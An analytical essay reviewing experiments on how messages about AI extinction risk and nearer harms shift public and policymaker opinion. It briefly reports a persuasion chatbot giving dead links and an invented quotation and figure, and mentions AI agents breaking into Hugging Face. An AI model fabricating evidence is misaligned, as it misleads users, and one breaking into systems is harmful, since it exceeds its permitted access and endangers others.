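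The Harvard audience also heard counterarguments, and most of those who changed their answers raised them. The difference from the AI Impacts poll may be that Soares could reply to the counterarguments. A reader of the AI Impacts post suggested putting a reply after each counterargument, which would make the poll more like the event. But the Harvard audience was also much more sympathetic, so this explanation is a guess.

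The argument from expert opinion, which advocates use constantly, did worst at raising estimates. Another reader pointed to a likely reason. Participants read that experts give substantial credence, such as 5%, to human extinction, but their own estimates had started at a mean of 24% and a median of 11%, so anyone who trusted the experts had good reason to lower their estimate. Telling Dana, the nurse, that the typical AI researcher sees a 5% chance of extinction may alarm her if she had never considered the risk, but will reassure her if she had guessed 25%.

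### Why upward movement alone misleads

The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to inform the public about such risks, tested news articles and videos that people could come across. Its first round involved 500 American and Dutch adults in groups of 50 (Otto 2023, *Paper Summary*). Each group read or watched one item, such as a short explainer from Vox or a CNN segment on Stephen Hawking's warnings. The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

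The observatory also asked people to list the three events most likely to cause extinction in the next hundred years. It counted its message as effective for anyone who added AI to the list afterward or moved it higher. By this measure, awareness increased for 40% of participants on average, ranging from 26% to 64% depending on the item. Awareness had plenty of room to increase because more than 90% of participants had not mentioned AI or robots at first, according to the author's reply to a reader of the Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary*. They had instead named things like climate change, an asteroid or a pandemic.

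Vasco Grilo, a commenter on Otto's summary, objected that this method treats people who moved down as if they had not moved. Suppose 100 people read an article that has no effect, but 15 of them give a higher number the second time and 15 give a lower one, all because they forgot their first answer. The average change is zero, but counting only upward moves gives the article a success rate of 15%. In the AI Impacts poll, the same method would give 20%, compared with a net figure of 5%.

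The list of three events also tests memory as much as belief, since someone who has just read an article about AI and extinction will naturally think of AI when asked about extinction a minute later. The 6.8-point rise in the average estimate is better evidence because an average includes the people who moved down, although the rise could still contain demand effects. The sample came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and Peter Wildeford warned in the comments that its users are unusually liberal and educated.

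Existential Risk Observatory's *AI x-risk in the news* reports on a second round in April 2023, with 350 Americans and seven media items. An essay by Yudkowsky in *Time* raised the average estimate by 11 points, the most of any item, while a Fox News article and another *Time* essay raised it by about 4 points. Concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

The two rounds allow a rough check on whether returns were falling. ChatGPT became famous between them, and the share of participants who mentioned AI before seeing anything rose from 6.9% to 12.3%. But the seven items in the second round raised estimates by about 7.6 points on average, slightly more than in the first. The small increase means little, because the rounds used different items and the second had no Dutch participants. At most, the results suggest that returns held steady while nearly nine in ten people still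 didn't think of AI as a likely cause of extinction. The two published rounds don't yet show a decrease, though someone from the observatory later guessed that its success rates were "probably decreasing over time", in a comment on a post by Mikhail Samin, who had built a chatbot to argue the case.

Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* uses an even more lopsided measure. Wilson gave each of 100 Americans one of four short texts and asked whether it had changed their concern about catastrophic risks. After an average of three minutes, 79% said they were more concerned and 81% more supportive of regulating AI. But the answer scale had one option for less concern, one for no change and three for more concern, so a person who chose at random would report more concern 60% of the time. Wilson scored the answers from −1 to +3. Random answers would average +1.0, and the real average was +1.5.

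Wilson's participants also judged their own change, which makes it easy to give the answer the researcher seems to want. Twenty of them were friends and family of a researcher who had been talking to them about AI risk for months. Cohen's f, which was 0.228, measures how much the four texts differed from one another, and those differences were not statistically significant. Wilson misreads it as a sign that the texts had a moderate impact on concern. The text about expert opinion did about as well as the average text in this study, perhaps because Wilson asked about concern rather than a probability, so participants could not lower their answers towards the low probabilities that experts give.

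### Experiments with comparison groups

Comparing readers with people who didn't read the message is the most reliable way to remove the effects of forgetfulness and random answers, since both groups answer equally carelessly. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna's master's dissertation at Oxford, made this comparison with 1,200 Americans. Three groups read different articles on how advanced AI might cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control, and a control group read none. In the control group, 2% called the existential risk extremely high, compared with 9% of those who read the article focused on the dangers. That is a persuasion rate of about 7% by the demanding standard of calling the risk extremely high. All three articles also increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Johanna cautions that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses,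 but its main results are more informative than those of the uncontrolled tests.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran the largest experiment, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, to test the common objection that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. In three studies in 2024, they randomly assigned 10,800 people, mostly Americans, to see either no headlines (the control group) or five headlines with short introductory texts on one of three topics: AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

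The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale in the third study, the increase of 0.31 was no longer significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for multiple comparisons. Some correction was necessary because they had preregistered 69 hypotheses, and a few would probably look significant by chance.

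Their evidence on whether talk of extinction distracts people from immediate harms is mixed but mostly reassuring for those who talk about extinction. In the first study, the same headlines also made people think AI more capable of causing immediate harms, by 0.18 points. In the second study, people rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale after the extinction headlines. This is the best evidence critics have, but with the correction it just missed statistical significance. In the larger third study, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction, well within chance. Throughout, people thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

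Participants rated each risk separately, so they didn't have to choose between them. They could give both bias and extinction high scores, but a newspaper has one front page and a committee may have time for only one hearing. Hoes and Gilardi's results are good evidence that warnings about extinction don't make ordinary people stop caring about present harms, but weaker evidence about what editors or legislators do with limited time.

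A change in belief may also fail to change what people want from government. Anil Menon of the University of California, Merced, and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University tested this on 2,440 American adults, using forecasts about jobs rather than extinction, in an experiment summarized in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). A control group received no forecast, and the others read that experts expected AI to replace workers in a wide range of professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060.

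Reading any of the forecasts made people somewhat more concerned about unemployment, but earlier dates did not generally make them more concerned than later ones. The forecasts did not change their support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) adds that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss by itself, possibly because it seemed more credible. The experiment took place in March 2024, when a forecast for 2026 may have sounded absurd. After two more years of AI progress, people might believe a similar forecast, but Menon and Zhang's result is a reason not to assume that a closer deadline will make people demand action.

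Johanna's readers became more supportive of regulation, so worry is sometimes linked to support for policy. An agency that decides whether to approve dangerous products may seem an obvious response to a catastrophe, while a basic income is a large, partisan change that people have argued about for years.

### Chatbots that argue the case

*We've automated x-risk-pilling people* (Samin, October 2025) introduced a chatbot that tries to convince visitors that AI is likely to kill everyone. Unlike an article, it can answer each person's objections. In conversations with people from Uber drivers to MPs' staff, Samin had found that their questions usually revealed which piece of the argument they were missing, and the chatbot tries to supply that piece.

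After a reply, the chatbot asks how helpful it was, on a scale from 0, "Not at all", to 10, "Completely changed my mind". The first 24 ratings had a median of 5 and an average of 4.46. These ratings are very weak evidence about persuasion. Samin acknowledges that people who leave a rating may differ from those who don't, and at least one person gave a zero because they were already convinced. A rating of 5 could mean a change from 10% to 30%, or just polite thanks for a useful explanation. The observatory's commenter suggested asking visitors to list likely causes of extinction before and after. That would be better, especially with a control group.

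Larger experiments on other subjects suggest that the method is promising. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed political issues with a chatbot for an average of nine minutes. These conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed message written by AI, which implies that the message moved opinion by about 7 points on a 100-point scale and a conversation by about 10. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than human experts. The experiment matched people at random with an AI or a human persuader, without telling them which. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral, to separate the effect of the argument from the effect of chatting.

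It is less clear whether this would help an AI safety campaign. The UK AI Security Institute notes that the most persuasive conversations were long and dense with information, and that people may not choose to have them outside a paid study. A website also has to be open about its purpose. One visitor to Samin's said they were on guard from the start because the site was so plainly meant to convince people. In a July 2026 experiment where a chatbot argued for a policy campaign, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people the chatbot was meant to persuade them made it less persuasive.

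The UK AI Security Institute found that the techniques that made chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate. One critic of Samin's chatbot asked it about expert opinion, received dead links and an invented quotation and figure (69%), and called it a "lying propaganda bot". Samin replied that the chatbot rarely discusses surveys, that it had been clear elsewhere that most researchers don't expect doom, and that its main arguments are valid. Even so, a user who finds one false citation may distrust everything else on the site.

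Another commenter asked whether the same method could persuade people that vaccines are dangerous. Samin answered that the chatbot works because it is right. But experiments suggest that chatbots can be persuasive whether or not they are right. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) reports that conversations with a chatbot reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20%, while *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) shows that chatbots can also increase such belief. So if a chatbot convinces many people that AI will kill everyone, that is evidence that the chatbot is persuasive but hardly any evidence about AI risk.

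Language models don't express such an extreme view by default. Kauk asked 241 models AI Impacts' question about extinction or disempowerment and got a median of 10%, with the middle 90% of estimates between 3.5% and 15.8%. Samin's chatbot, by contrast, insisted on near certainty. When one visitor told it that humanity was playing Russian roulette with five of six chambers loaded and ought to stop, the chatbot kept insisting that all six were loaded. The visitor already agreed about what to do, so arguing for a higher risk served no useful purpose.

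### The effects compared

None of the researchers who tested AI risk messages in the table contacted participants again to find out whether the effect had lasted.

| Experiment | People | Comparison group | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kestin and Soares | 89 | None | Estimated probability up 6 points |
| AI Impacts, main round | 500 | One irrelevant argument | Estimated probability up 1.3 points |
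| Otto, first media test | 500 | None | Estimated probability up 6.8 points |
| Existential Risk Observatory, second media test | 350 | None | Estimated probability up 4 to 11 points |
| Wilson | 100 | None | 79% said they were more concerned |
| Johanna | 1,200 | Yes | 9% called the risk extremely high, against 2% of controls |
| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800 | Yes | AI's capability to cause catastrophe up 0.25 to 0.28 on a five-point scale |
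| UC Merced | 2,440 | Yes | Slightly more concern about unemployment, no change on policy |
| Samin | 24 | None | Median rating of 5 out of 10 |

The Harvard talk and the observatory's first test raised estimates by nearly the same number of points, but from very different starting levels. Converted to odds, the average estimate rose by about 29% at Harvard and about 63% in the observatory's test, compared with about 7% in the AI Impacts poll. These figures are rough because they use group averages rather than each person's answers. They still suggest that a short video or article shown to people who had barely thought about AI can have at least as large an effect as an hour with an audience that came out of interest.

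The uncontrolled tests also tend to report larger effects. The observatory's second test raised concern by 7% to 15% of the length of its scale, while Hoes and Gilardi's headlines raised their measure by 6% to 7%. Demand effects would produce a gap in this direction, but some of it may exist because headlines are shorter than articles and the questions differed.

The experiments with known dates all took place before the warnings of September 2026. The observatory's participants came from a public in which about one person in ten thought of AI when asked about extinction. Their response to an article in 2023 is weak evidence of how Americans would respond now that most have followed news of AI companies calling for a slowdown.

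### How long the effects last

The closest thing to a follow-up study of persuasion about AI risk comes from Vael Gates's interviews with researchers. In *Quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers*, 51% said five to six months later that the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. This is encouraging for long personal conversations, but the result is self-reported, and a lasting effect could mean anything from new interest in the subject to a much higher estimate of the danger.

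Better evidence on persistence comes from other political topics. Coppock (2017) followed up participants in 18 survey experiments and found that about half the original effect remained after 10 days. The effects of messages that gave people new information lasted longer than those of messages that only framed an issue differently. If the same is true of AI risk, experiments that measure opinion only straight after the message will miss an advantage of direct argument, which could have less effect than a frame at first but more two weeks later.

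Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, found that op-eds shifted readers' views on their subjects by the equivalent of 10 to 20 percentage points. About half of the initial gap between readers and non-readers closed in the first 10 days, but the remaining gap changed little and lasted at least a month. The participants included elites as well as ordinary readers.

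Chatbot experiments differ on how long persuasion lasts. *The Levers of Political Persuasion* reports that 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month after the conversation, but the fall in conspiracy beliefs persisted for two months. Perhaps the people who held those beliefs had never heard detailed evidence against them, and a reply to their own reasons may be harder to forget than a general argument.

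If changes in opinion on AI risk faded like those on British politics or in Coppock's experiments, the 6.8-point rise in the observatory's first test would shrink to about 2.5 to 3.5 points within weeks. Confident rebuttals could speed up this decline, and new incidents could slow it.

Much less is known about the effect of a second exposure, although that is what most campaigns now deliver. *Dynamic Persuasion*, a set of experiments on partisan media, found that one short article or video clip could still influence people up to a week later. The experiments also suggest that measuring how effects build up over several exposures would be much harder. A second film about AI risk might add almost nothing to the first, or it might restore what people had forgotten, and a test the size of any in the table could easily fail to distinguish the two.

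## Experiments that compare framings

A message about extinction can change people's beliefs and still be a poor choice for a campaign if a message about jobs or children would win more support for the same money. Two recent experiments compared messages about different harms, and extinction came last in both. How much this should worry advocates of blunt warnings depends on what the experiments measured.

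### Which message people find most compelling

In October 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which researches public opinion on AI, and two partner organizations tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. They wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

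Each participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, picked at random, and the participant chose the most and least compelling. Pollsters call this method maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. They like it because people tend to rate every message highly when they see them one at a time, and MaxDiff makes them choose. It also yields a lot of information from a modest sample, since each message appeared about 3,500 times.

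A simple way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people chose it as worst from the number of times they chose it as best, then divide by the number of times it appeared. If a message about jobs appears 3,500 times, and people choose it as best 1,400 times and as worst 500 times, it scores 900/3,500, or about +0.26. A message about extinction that appears equally often, and that people choose as best 600 times and as worst 1,300 times, scores −0.20.

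In the real test, messages about jobs had the highest average score. Messages about children also did well, and their scores varied least from one message to another. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest participants. People were more likely to choose inequality, mental health and existential risk as least compelling, and existential risk had the lowest score overall. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

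With only three messages per theme, one bad message can noticeably lower the average. That happened to mental health, where people disliked a message written as if by someone whose AI therapist had made them doubt what was real. Without it, the theme would have scored about zero. Trippenbach and colleagues found that a message's theme mattered more than its style, so better wording might not have helped existential risk much. But the short format may have put that theme at a disadvantage. People already know how someone loses a job, so one sentence is enough, while the claim that AI could kill everyone sounds arbitrary without an explanation of how it could happen.

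### Why extinction might put people off

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons to avoid the theme of extinction. One comes from terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people anxious, and that they protect themselves by dismissing the reminder or holding more firmly to what they already believe. On this view, a title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* attracts attention but then makes people defensive, so they reject it.

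Another reason is that people underestimate compound growth. If an AI system's ability on some measure doubled every four months, it would be 8 times as high after a year and 512 times as high after three. Someone who extended the first year's gain in a straight line would expect it to be only 22 times as high. Scenarios in which AI systems build better AI systems depend on this kind of growth, so they can feel unrealistic even to educated readers.

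Trippenbach and colleagues also point to the self-reference effect, people's tendency to remember information better when they can connect it to themselves. A parent can easily imagine a child confiding in a chatbot, whereas nobody has lived through an AI takeover. After seeing examples in the news, people may think tragedies involving children and chatbots are more common than they are.

The test can't distinguish between these explanations, but its results fit the last one better than the first. The theme of weapons of mass destruction also reminds people of death, yet it did better than inequality, which does not. The theme of children did well even though focus group participants kept bringing up two teenagers who had died, Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine. If reminders of death were the main problem, these themes should have done badly too.

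Trippenbach and colleagues consider a possible counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which showed a nuclear war and affected public opinion and policy. They argue that nuclear war was not abstract to its viewers, who had learned about Hiroshima at school and many of whom remembered the Second World War. By the same reasoning, warnings about AI should become easier to take seriously once AI has done something alarming. The Seismic test took place nine months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so its ranking may be out of date.

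### What a ranking leaves out

MaxDiff only ranks messages against one another, so it doesn't measure how good any of the 18 were. Seismic also didn't ask participants what they believed before and after reading, or count how many of them signed or wrote anything. Messages that participants found "compelling" may not be persuasive, since in AI Impacts' poll of 500 people, readers' opinion of an argument was a poor guide to whether it changed their estimates.

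A message can rank first because many people already agree with it. In Seismic's earlier survey of five countries, 57% of people were already concerned about AI's effect on jobs. They would find a message about jobs compelling without being convinced of anything new. A message about extinction might annoy most readers and still persuade more people, because more of them start out unconvinced. The ranking is therefore almost no guide to how many more people each message would convince.

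It may be a better guide to which message will get people who are already worried to act, but what they do may not be political. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics. They thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. If Dana, the nurse, responds to a message about automation by enrolling in an evening course, the message has changed her behavior without helping any campaign.

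### Which message makes people willing to act

In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies protest movements, measured how willing people were to act after reading about the harms of AI. *The Data Center Fight Is Going Global* (Rogers, Levin and Eubanks, 2026) describes a randomized trial with 3,467 participants and 11 arguments about AI, including its effects on the environment, job losses, biased algorithms, surveillance and human extinction. The participants were British adults, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology entrepreneur who wants advocates to talk about nearer harms.

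Environmental harm scored highest on the lab's index, at 100. Jobs scored 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14, the lowest. Anger, rather than fear or anxiety, was the emotion most strongly linked to action.

The top score is exactly 100, so the index most likely measures each argument against the best one. If so, a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people were willing to act. Like MaxDiff, the index also wouldn't show whether people who read about extinction were more willing to act than people who had read nothing.

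However, the trial did include a real action, signing a petition for AI regulation, which more than a quarter of participants had done by the end. That total does not show which arguments led people to sign. If each person read one argument and the groups were equal in size, about 315 people read each argument. With a quarter of them signing, the signing rates for two arguments could differ by almost 7 percentage points through chance alone, so the trial could identify a very good or very bad argument but not rank the ones in the middle.

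The two experiments had similar results for extinction but not for jobs, which came first in Seismic's experiment and well behind the environment in Social Change Lab's. Part of the difference is that Seismic did not test the environment, and Social Change Lab did not test an argument about children and AI companions. Americans and Britons may also respond differently, and the messages people admire may not be the ones that get them to act. In two large experiments on other subjects, the size of a chatbot's effect on people's attitudes did not predict its effect on actions such as signing petitions or giving to charity.

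Rogers and her co-authors have a plausible explanation for why the environmental framing leads. A data center needs a planning application, a water permit and approval from elected officials, so worried residents have a local decision to influence. They have no comparable decision to influence on superintelligence. Rogers and colleagues cite a Gallup poll in which 71% of Americans opposed having an AI data center in their area, while 53% opposed a nuclear power plant.

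This would explain why anger did better than fear. People get angry at someone, and a company that wants the town's water is an obvious target. Companies can also be blamed for extinction risk, but advocates often present the danger as the result of a race that no company can leave on its own. That account is more accurate but probably makes people less angry.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports the same difference outside the laboratory. In February 2026, about 300 people came to PauseAI's largest protest yet. Around the same time, a petition against one data center in a small Pennsylvania town gathered more than 1,800 signatures. The comparison favors the petition, because signing takes a minute and a march takes most of a day. But that many signatures is unusual for a small town, and the project was abandoned.

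There are reasons to be cautious about applying the trial to campaigns. The lab itself warned in a funding request, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, that messages which work in controlled settings might not work in the real world. The same page lists the Climate Emergency Fund, which also pays for organizing against data centers, among the lab's recent donors. Because the lab registered its plans in advance, it had less freedom to choose a result that a donor would like. A repeat of the trial by researchers with no stake in either cause would still be useful.

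### Authority against a real incident

Focus groups that the research firm Engagious ran in 2026 suggest that the problem with messages about extinction may be that people find them implausible, as much as the theme itself. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two rounds, on July 28 and 29 and on August 13 and 20, with conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial up or down as they listen to a script, so researchers can see which passages they respond to well or badly.

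Engagious expected a script to work best if it began with concerns people already had, such as jobs, data centers and children, used the credibility gained there to introduce catastrophic risk, and ended with regulation. In the first round, the script's reason to worry about catastrophe was that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

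More details of the Hugging Face break-in came out before the second round, and Engagious replaced the three executives with a simple account of the incident. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the account had a sizable persuasive effect and that listeners no longer treated warnings of future catastrophe as fearmongering.

Both scripts started with everyday harms, but in the first these were not enough to make catastrophe plausible to conservatives. For the successful second script, Engagious added a fact that most listeners did not know, which makes the second round closer to direct argument than to framing. The result also suggests that marginal returns were still high in August for people who had not heard the news. Fewer such people would have been left by late September, after weeks of headlines about AI companies.

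The evidence is thin. Focus groups are small, and Engagious gives no participant numbers. Participants weren't randomly assigned to the two scripts, so those in the second round may have been easier to convince. The script also changed in other ways, any of which could have helped. The new version included an open admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, which prompted people to mention *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. It also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which users did not believe about themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanizing.

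*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* casts some doubt on the idea that an incident has to be real. The most compelling story it tested was the only invented one, about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. The others came from news reports. The break-in at Hugging Face was real but had no victim whom a reader could picture. An experiment could separate the effect of a real incident from that of an identifiable victim by giving people a real or an invented incident, with or without a named victim, and then asking how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

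The focus groups also responded to six policies:

- government testing of AI systems by the Department of Energy
- compulsory reporting of worrying incidents
- a "kill switch" for emergencies
- tighter export controls on AI chips
- freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress does nothing
- more local say over data centers

In the first round, people supported these whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives accepted government action grudgingly and preferred specific measures to "more regulation". Some conservative men objected that American rules would not restrain China, and most of those men favored a binding international agreement.

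An advocate who wants only these policies may not need to persuade people about extinction. People expect precautions like kill switches and incident reports for any dangerous machine, just as they expect a factory to have an emergency stop button. It is less clear that the same participants would have supported a halt to the development of superintelligence, which would require giving up more and makes little sense to people who don't believe in the danger.

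### Two experiments on present-day harms

A survey experiment from May 2024 shows how far an article about ordinary harms can shift opinion. Its 3,165 American respondents all read a one-sentence definition of AI. A comparison group read nothing more, while others also read a mock news article of about 400 words on either AI's benefits or its risks. Both articles covered the same subjects, such as jobs, health care and education. The one on risks warned, for example, that students might stop learning to write.

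On seven-point scales, the article on risks made people's expectations of AI 0.80 points more negative and lowered their support for developing it by 0.67 points. It raised support for federal regulation by only 0.21 points. The article on benefits made expectations 0.40 points more positive but had no detectable effect on support for regulation. Optimistic messages from the industry may therefore make people like AI more without reducing their support for regulation.

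The article mixed several harms, so the experiment cannot show which one was responsible. It gave readers information as well as emphasis, so some of the change may have come from new beliefs rather than from giving different weight to existing ones. The researchers also removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but did not apply this test to the comparison group. The remaining readers were probably more attentive than the people they were compared with, which may have exaggerated the effect.

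The FrameWorks Institute is an American non-profit that studies how to communicate about social issues. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes three survey experiments with 7,867 American adults. Participants either read a short message about AI and bias or went straight to the questions. The surveys ran from July 2022 to March 2023, so some respondents answered before ChatGPT was released, and their reactions are now mainly of historical interest.

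The FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026) still gives advocates the advice that came out of this research. It recommends describing AI as an amplifier of biases already in its data, and mentioning the people who choose the data, design the system and decide how to use its results, so that the public will hold those people responsible.

This may be good advice about bias, but it could make a warning about loss of control harder to believe. In a pilot survey of 250 people, FrameWorks Institute's two most effective definitions described AI as detecting patterns in data, and made people less inclined to see it as sentient or conscious. The institute also listed as a misconception the idea that AI is completely autonomous and does not need humans to function. Someone who has learned that AI is a pattern-finding process with people in charge at every stage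 may find the news about Hugging Face puzzling. The institute did not test for this effect, and an advocate could avoid it by explaining that people build systems which then act without them.

### Does concern about jobs or children carry over?

Trippenbach and colleagues hope that worry about everyday harms will make AI a more important political issue, and that the resulting demand for action will produce laws that also reduce catastrophic risk. This is the central assumption behind nearer-term framings, and none of the experiments above tested it directly.

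Suppose a campaign tells Dana about chatbots that befriend lonely teenagers. She might conclude that AI companies release products they do not understand, and worry more about what they will release next. Her concern would then have carried over to catastrophic risk. Or she might never think about catastrophe but support a law that requires outside testing of every powerful new model, which would help anyway. Or she might ask for age checks, see her state require them, and stop worrying about AI. Concern about children would then have replaced concern about catastrophe, at least in how she votes.

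Some indirect evidence supports the second possibility. The May 2024 article on ordinary risks made readers 0.31 points more likely to agree that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI applications. That principle would apply to a dangerous frontier model as much as to a homework app. The support for testing and incident reports in the Engagious focus groups is also indirect evidence, since those measures are useful against several kinds of harm.

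Evidence about the first possibility is scarcer. Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about extinction did not reliably reduce concern about immediate harms, and in one study increased it. That is reassuring about carry-over from extinction to immediate harms, but the reverse may not hold, because people who fear job losses have a less obvious reason to expect extinction than people who fear extinction have to expect lesser harms.

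Supporters of nearer-term framings can also appeal to history. Molly Russell was a British teenager who died after seeing harmful material on Instagram, and the campaign that followed began with one family and one platform. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* traces Britain's Online Safety Act, which covers many platforms and harms and has grown since it passed, back to that campaign. The essay argues that AI rules could broaden in the same way, because testing, incident reporting and independent oversight are useful against both small and large harms. But it concedes that this is unproven for frontier AI and calls it "the claim most worth testing". The act broadened within the field of online harm. A comparable law on AI companions might be extended to tutors and toys without ever covering the systems that companies use to build their next models.

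Campaigns against data centers show more clearly how people can win without affecting catastrophic risk. Rogers and colleagues describe how campaigners in Uruguay went to court to find out how much drinking water a planned Google data center would use. The project went ahead after Google made it smaller and dropped its plan to cool it with water. That was a success for people worried about a drought, but it didn't affect what would run on the machines. Residents of the Dutch town of Zeewolde drove away a Meta data center in 2022, but the company could still build in other countries.

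An earlier Social Change Lab article in Waging Nonviolence (2025) similarly observed that protests over particular uses of AI were scattered, local and directed at specific harms rather than the larger risks. The table sets out why a victory on one concern may leave another unaffected. Its last two columns are a judgment rather than the result of a study.

| Concern | What might satisfy people | Effect on catastrophic risk |
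|---|---|---|
| Water and electricity | Moving a data center or changing how it is cooled | Little, unless restrictions in many places reduce total computing power |
| Children | Age checks and limits on AI companions | Little, unless the law also requires outside testing of powerful models |
| Jobs | Retraining or income support | Little, unless limits on automation cover AI research itself |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Tests of whether models help people make weapons | Less misuse, with some benefit against loss of control |
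| Loss of control | Limits on how fast companies build more capable systems | Direct, if the limits work |

The weapons theme may be the most useful one in the table for people who care about catastrophe. It did better than existential risk in the Seismic test, appealed to Trump voters and leads to policies that are at least partly what these people want. A jobs campaign could also ask for more than retraining. Some academics have suggested that mass unemployment could turn labor movements against AI and create enough pressure for an international ban on frontier research. But unions have often bargained for a share of the gains from new machines, and an AI company could afford to offer them a share.

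A nearer-term message can be worth using even if only part of the support it generates carries over to limits on frontier AI. Suppose an extinction message gets 14 people to contact their representatives, all asking for such limits. An environmental message that gets 100 people to do so produces more support for limits if more than 14 of them also ask for them. For a jobs message that gets 58 people to act, the share would have to be more than about 24%. These numbers are scores from Social Change Lab's index, which may not be proportional to the number of people who act, so they only illustrate the calculation. None of these studies estimated the share that carries over, which advocates need to know.

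Researchers could compare the framings by randomly assigning people to read an article about AI's risks to children, one about extinction, both, or neither. They would then ask everyone how likely a catastrophe is and whether they support age checks, outside testing of frontier models and limits on training. To see whether one concern replaces another, they could tell half of each group that lawmakers had agreed on age checks. If this news lowered support for the other measures, the agreement would have satisfied some of the demand for regulation. Ideally, researchers would also repeat the questions a month later and ask people to choose one bill for their representative to work on.

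### The case for plain warnings

Many advocates think the search for a better frame is a mistake. Nate Soares argued this in a 2025 essay, *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He urges people who fear that AI will kill everyone to say so, loudly and often, even if they work in policy. In his view, listeners treat a worry as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it, and are more likely to treat it as serious and sensible if the speaker does.

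If he is right, an experiment with written messages will underestimate the effect of blunt warnings. Participants who read a sentence on a screen and compare it with 17 others can't hear a tone of voice or ask a question. Soares's talk at Harvard was a much better setting, but a campaign that needs an hour of a willing listener's time will not reach many people like Dana.

An advocate who expects extinction but speaks only about jobs also misleads listeners about his motives. If they find out, they may discount what he said about jobs too. Critics already accuse AI safety groups and companies of hidden motives, and he would give them a good example.

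Some uses of framing are not dishonest in this way. Many people worry about both unemployment and extinction, and a speaker can begin with a true statement that the listener cares about. Even the title *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* objects only to putting extinction first. The Engagious script began with present harms, then said plainly that AI by itself might threaten humans. Soares's argument counts against a campaign that never mentions that threat, or a speaker who mentions it apologetically.

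Plain warnings also make it easier to ask for the right policy. A legislator who has heard only about chatbots and teenagers will write a bill about those. When an advocate later asks for limits on training, the legislator may feel that she has already dealt with AI, or wonder why nobody mentioned this before. A legislator who believes that a superintelligence could escape human control can see that age checks would not prevent it. She can also judge a compromise that her advisers did not foresee, which someone who knows only a slogan about jobs cannot do.

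People who favor nearer-term framings can fairly reply that a blunt warning may lead people to the right policy in principle but produce too few supporters to pass any policy. Imperfect AI laws in three states might be better than a perfect bill that has no sponsor. And someone who accepts that AI may kill everyone, but sees nothing to do about it, may try not to think about it.

The experiments can't settle this, because they measured different things. The closest thing to evidence that bluntness works is Yudkowsky's essay in *Time*, which raised readers' estimates of the danger more than any other item in the Existential Risk Observatory's second media test. That is compatible with last place in the Seismic test, because people can dislike a message and decline to march for it but still raise their estimates.

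Soares's advice may also suit some audiences better than others. Seismic and Social Change Lab tested members of the public, who can do little about superintelligence directly. A lawmaker has more power and more reason to want the full argument, and ControlAI has persuaded over a hundred British parliamentarians to support a statement that names extinction. A fairer test of plain warnings on the public would pair them with an action as definite as opposing a planning application, such as calling an undecided legislator about a named bill before a vote. If the extinction message still came last, the theme itself would be the problem, but if it caught up with the others, much of its earlier poor result would have come from leaving frightened people with nothing definite to do.

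## Policymakers: experiments and the record of lobbying campaigns

Ruthenis thinks US officials have already made up their minds and would give up on them, whereas Alfour thinks most lawmakers have never heard the case. He divides winning over a lawmaker into four steps: getting their attention, informing them, getting them to care and getting them to act. He thinks getting them to care is the easiest, since lawmakers want to stay alive like everyone else, and says ControlAI mostly skips it. If he is right, advocates with more money should spend it on arranging more meetings rather than on finding a better message.

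### What officials have heard

Surveys of officials give only indirect evidence on this. Researchers surveyed local US policymakers in 2022 and again in 2023, after ChatGPT had drawn wide attention to AI. The officials expected significant risks to society and expressed a mix of concern, optimism and uncertainty. But the survey dealt mainly with AI's effects on their communities and the country, and with particular regulations, so an official could have expressed concern without having heard that AI might escape human control.

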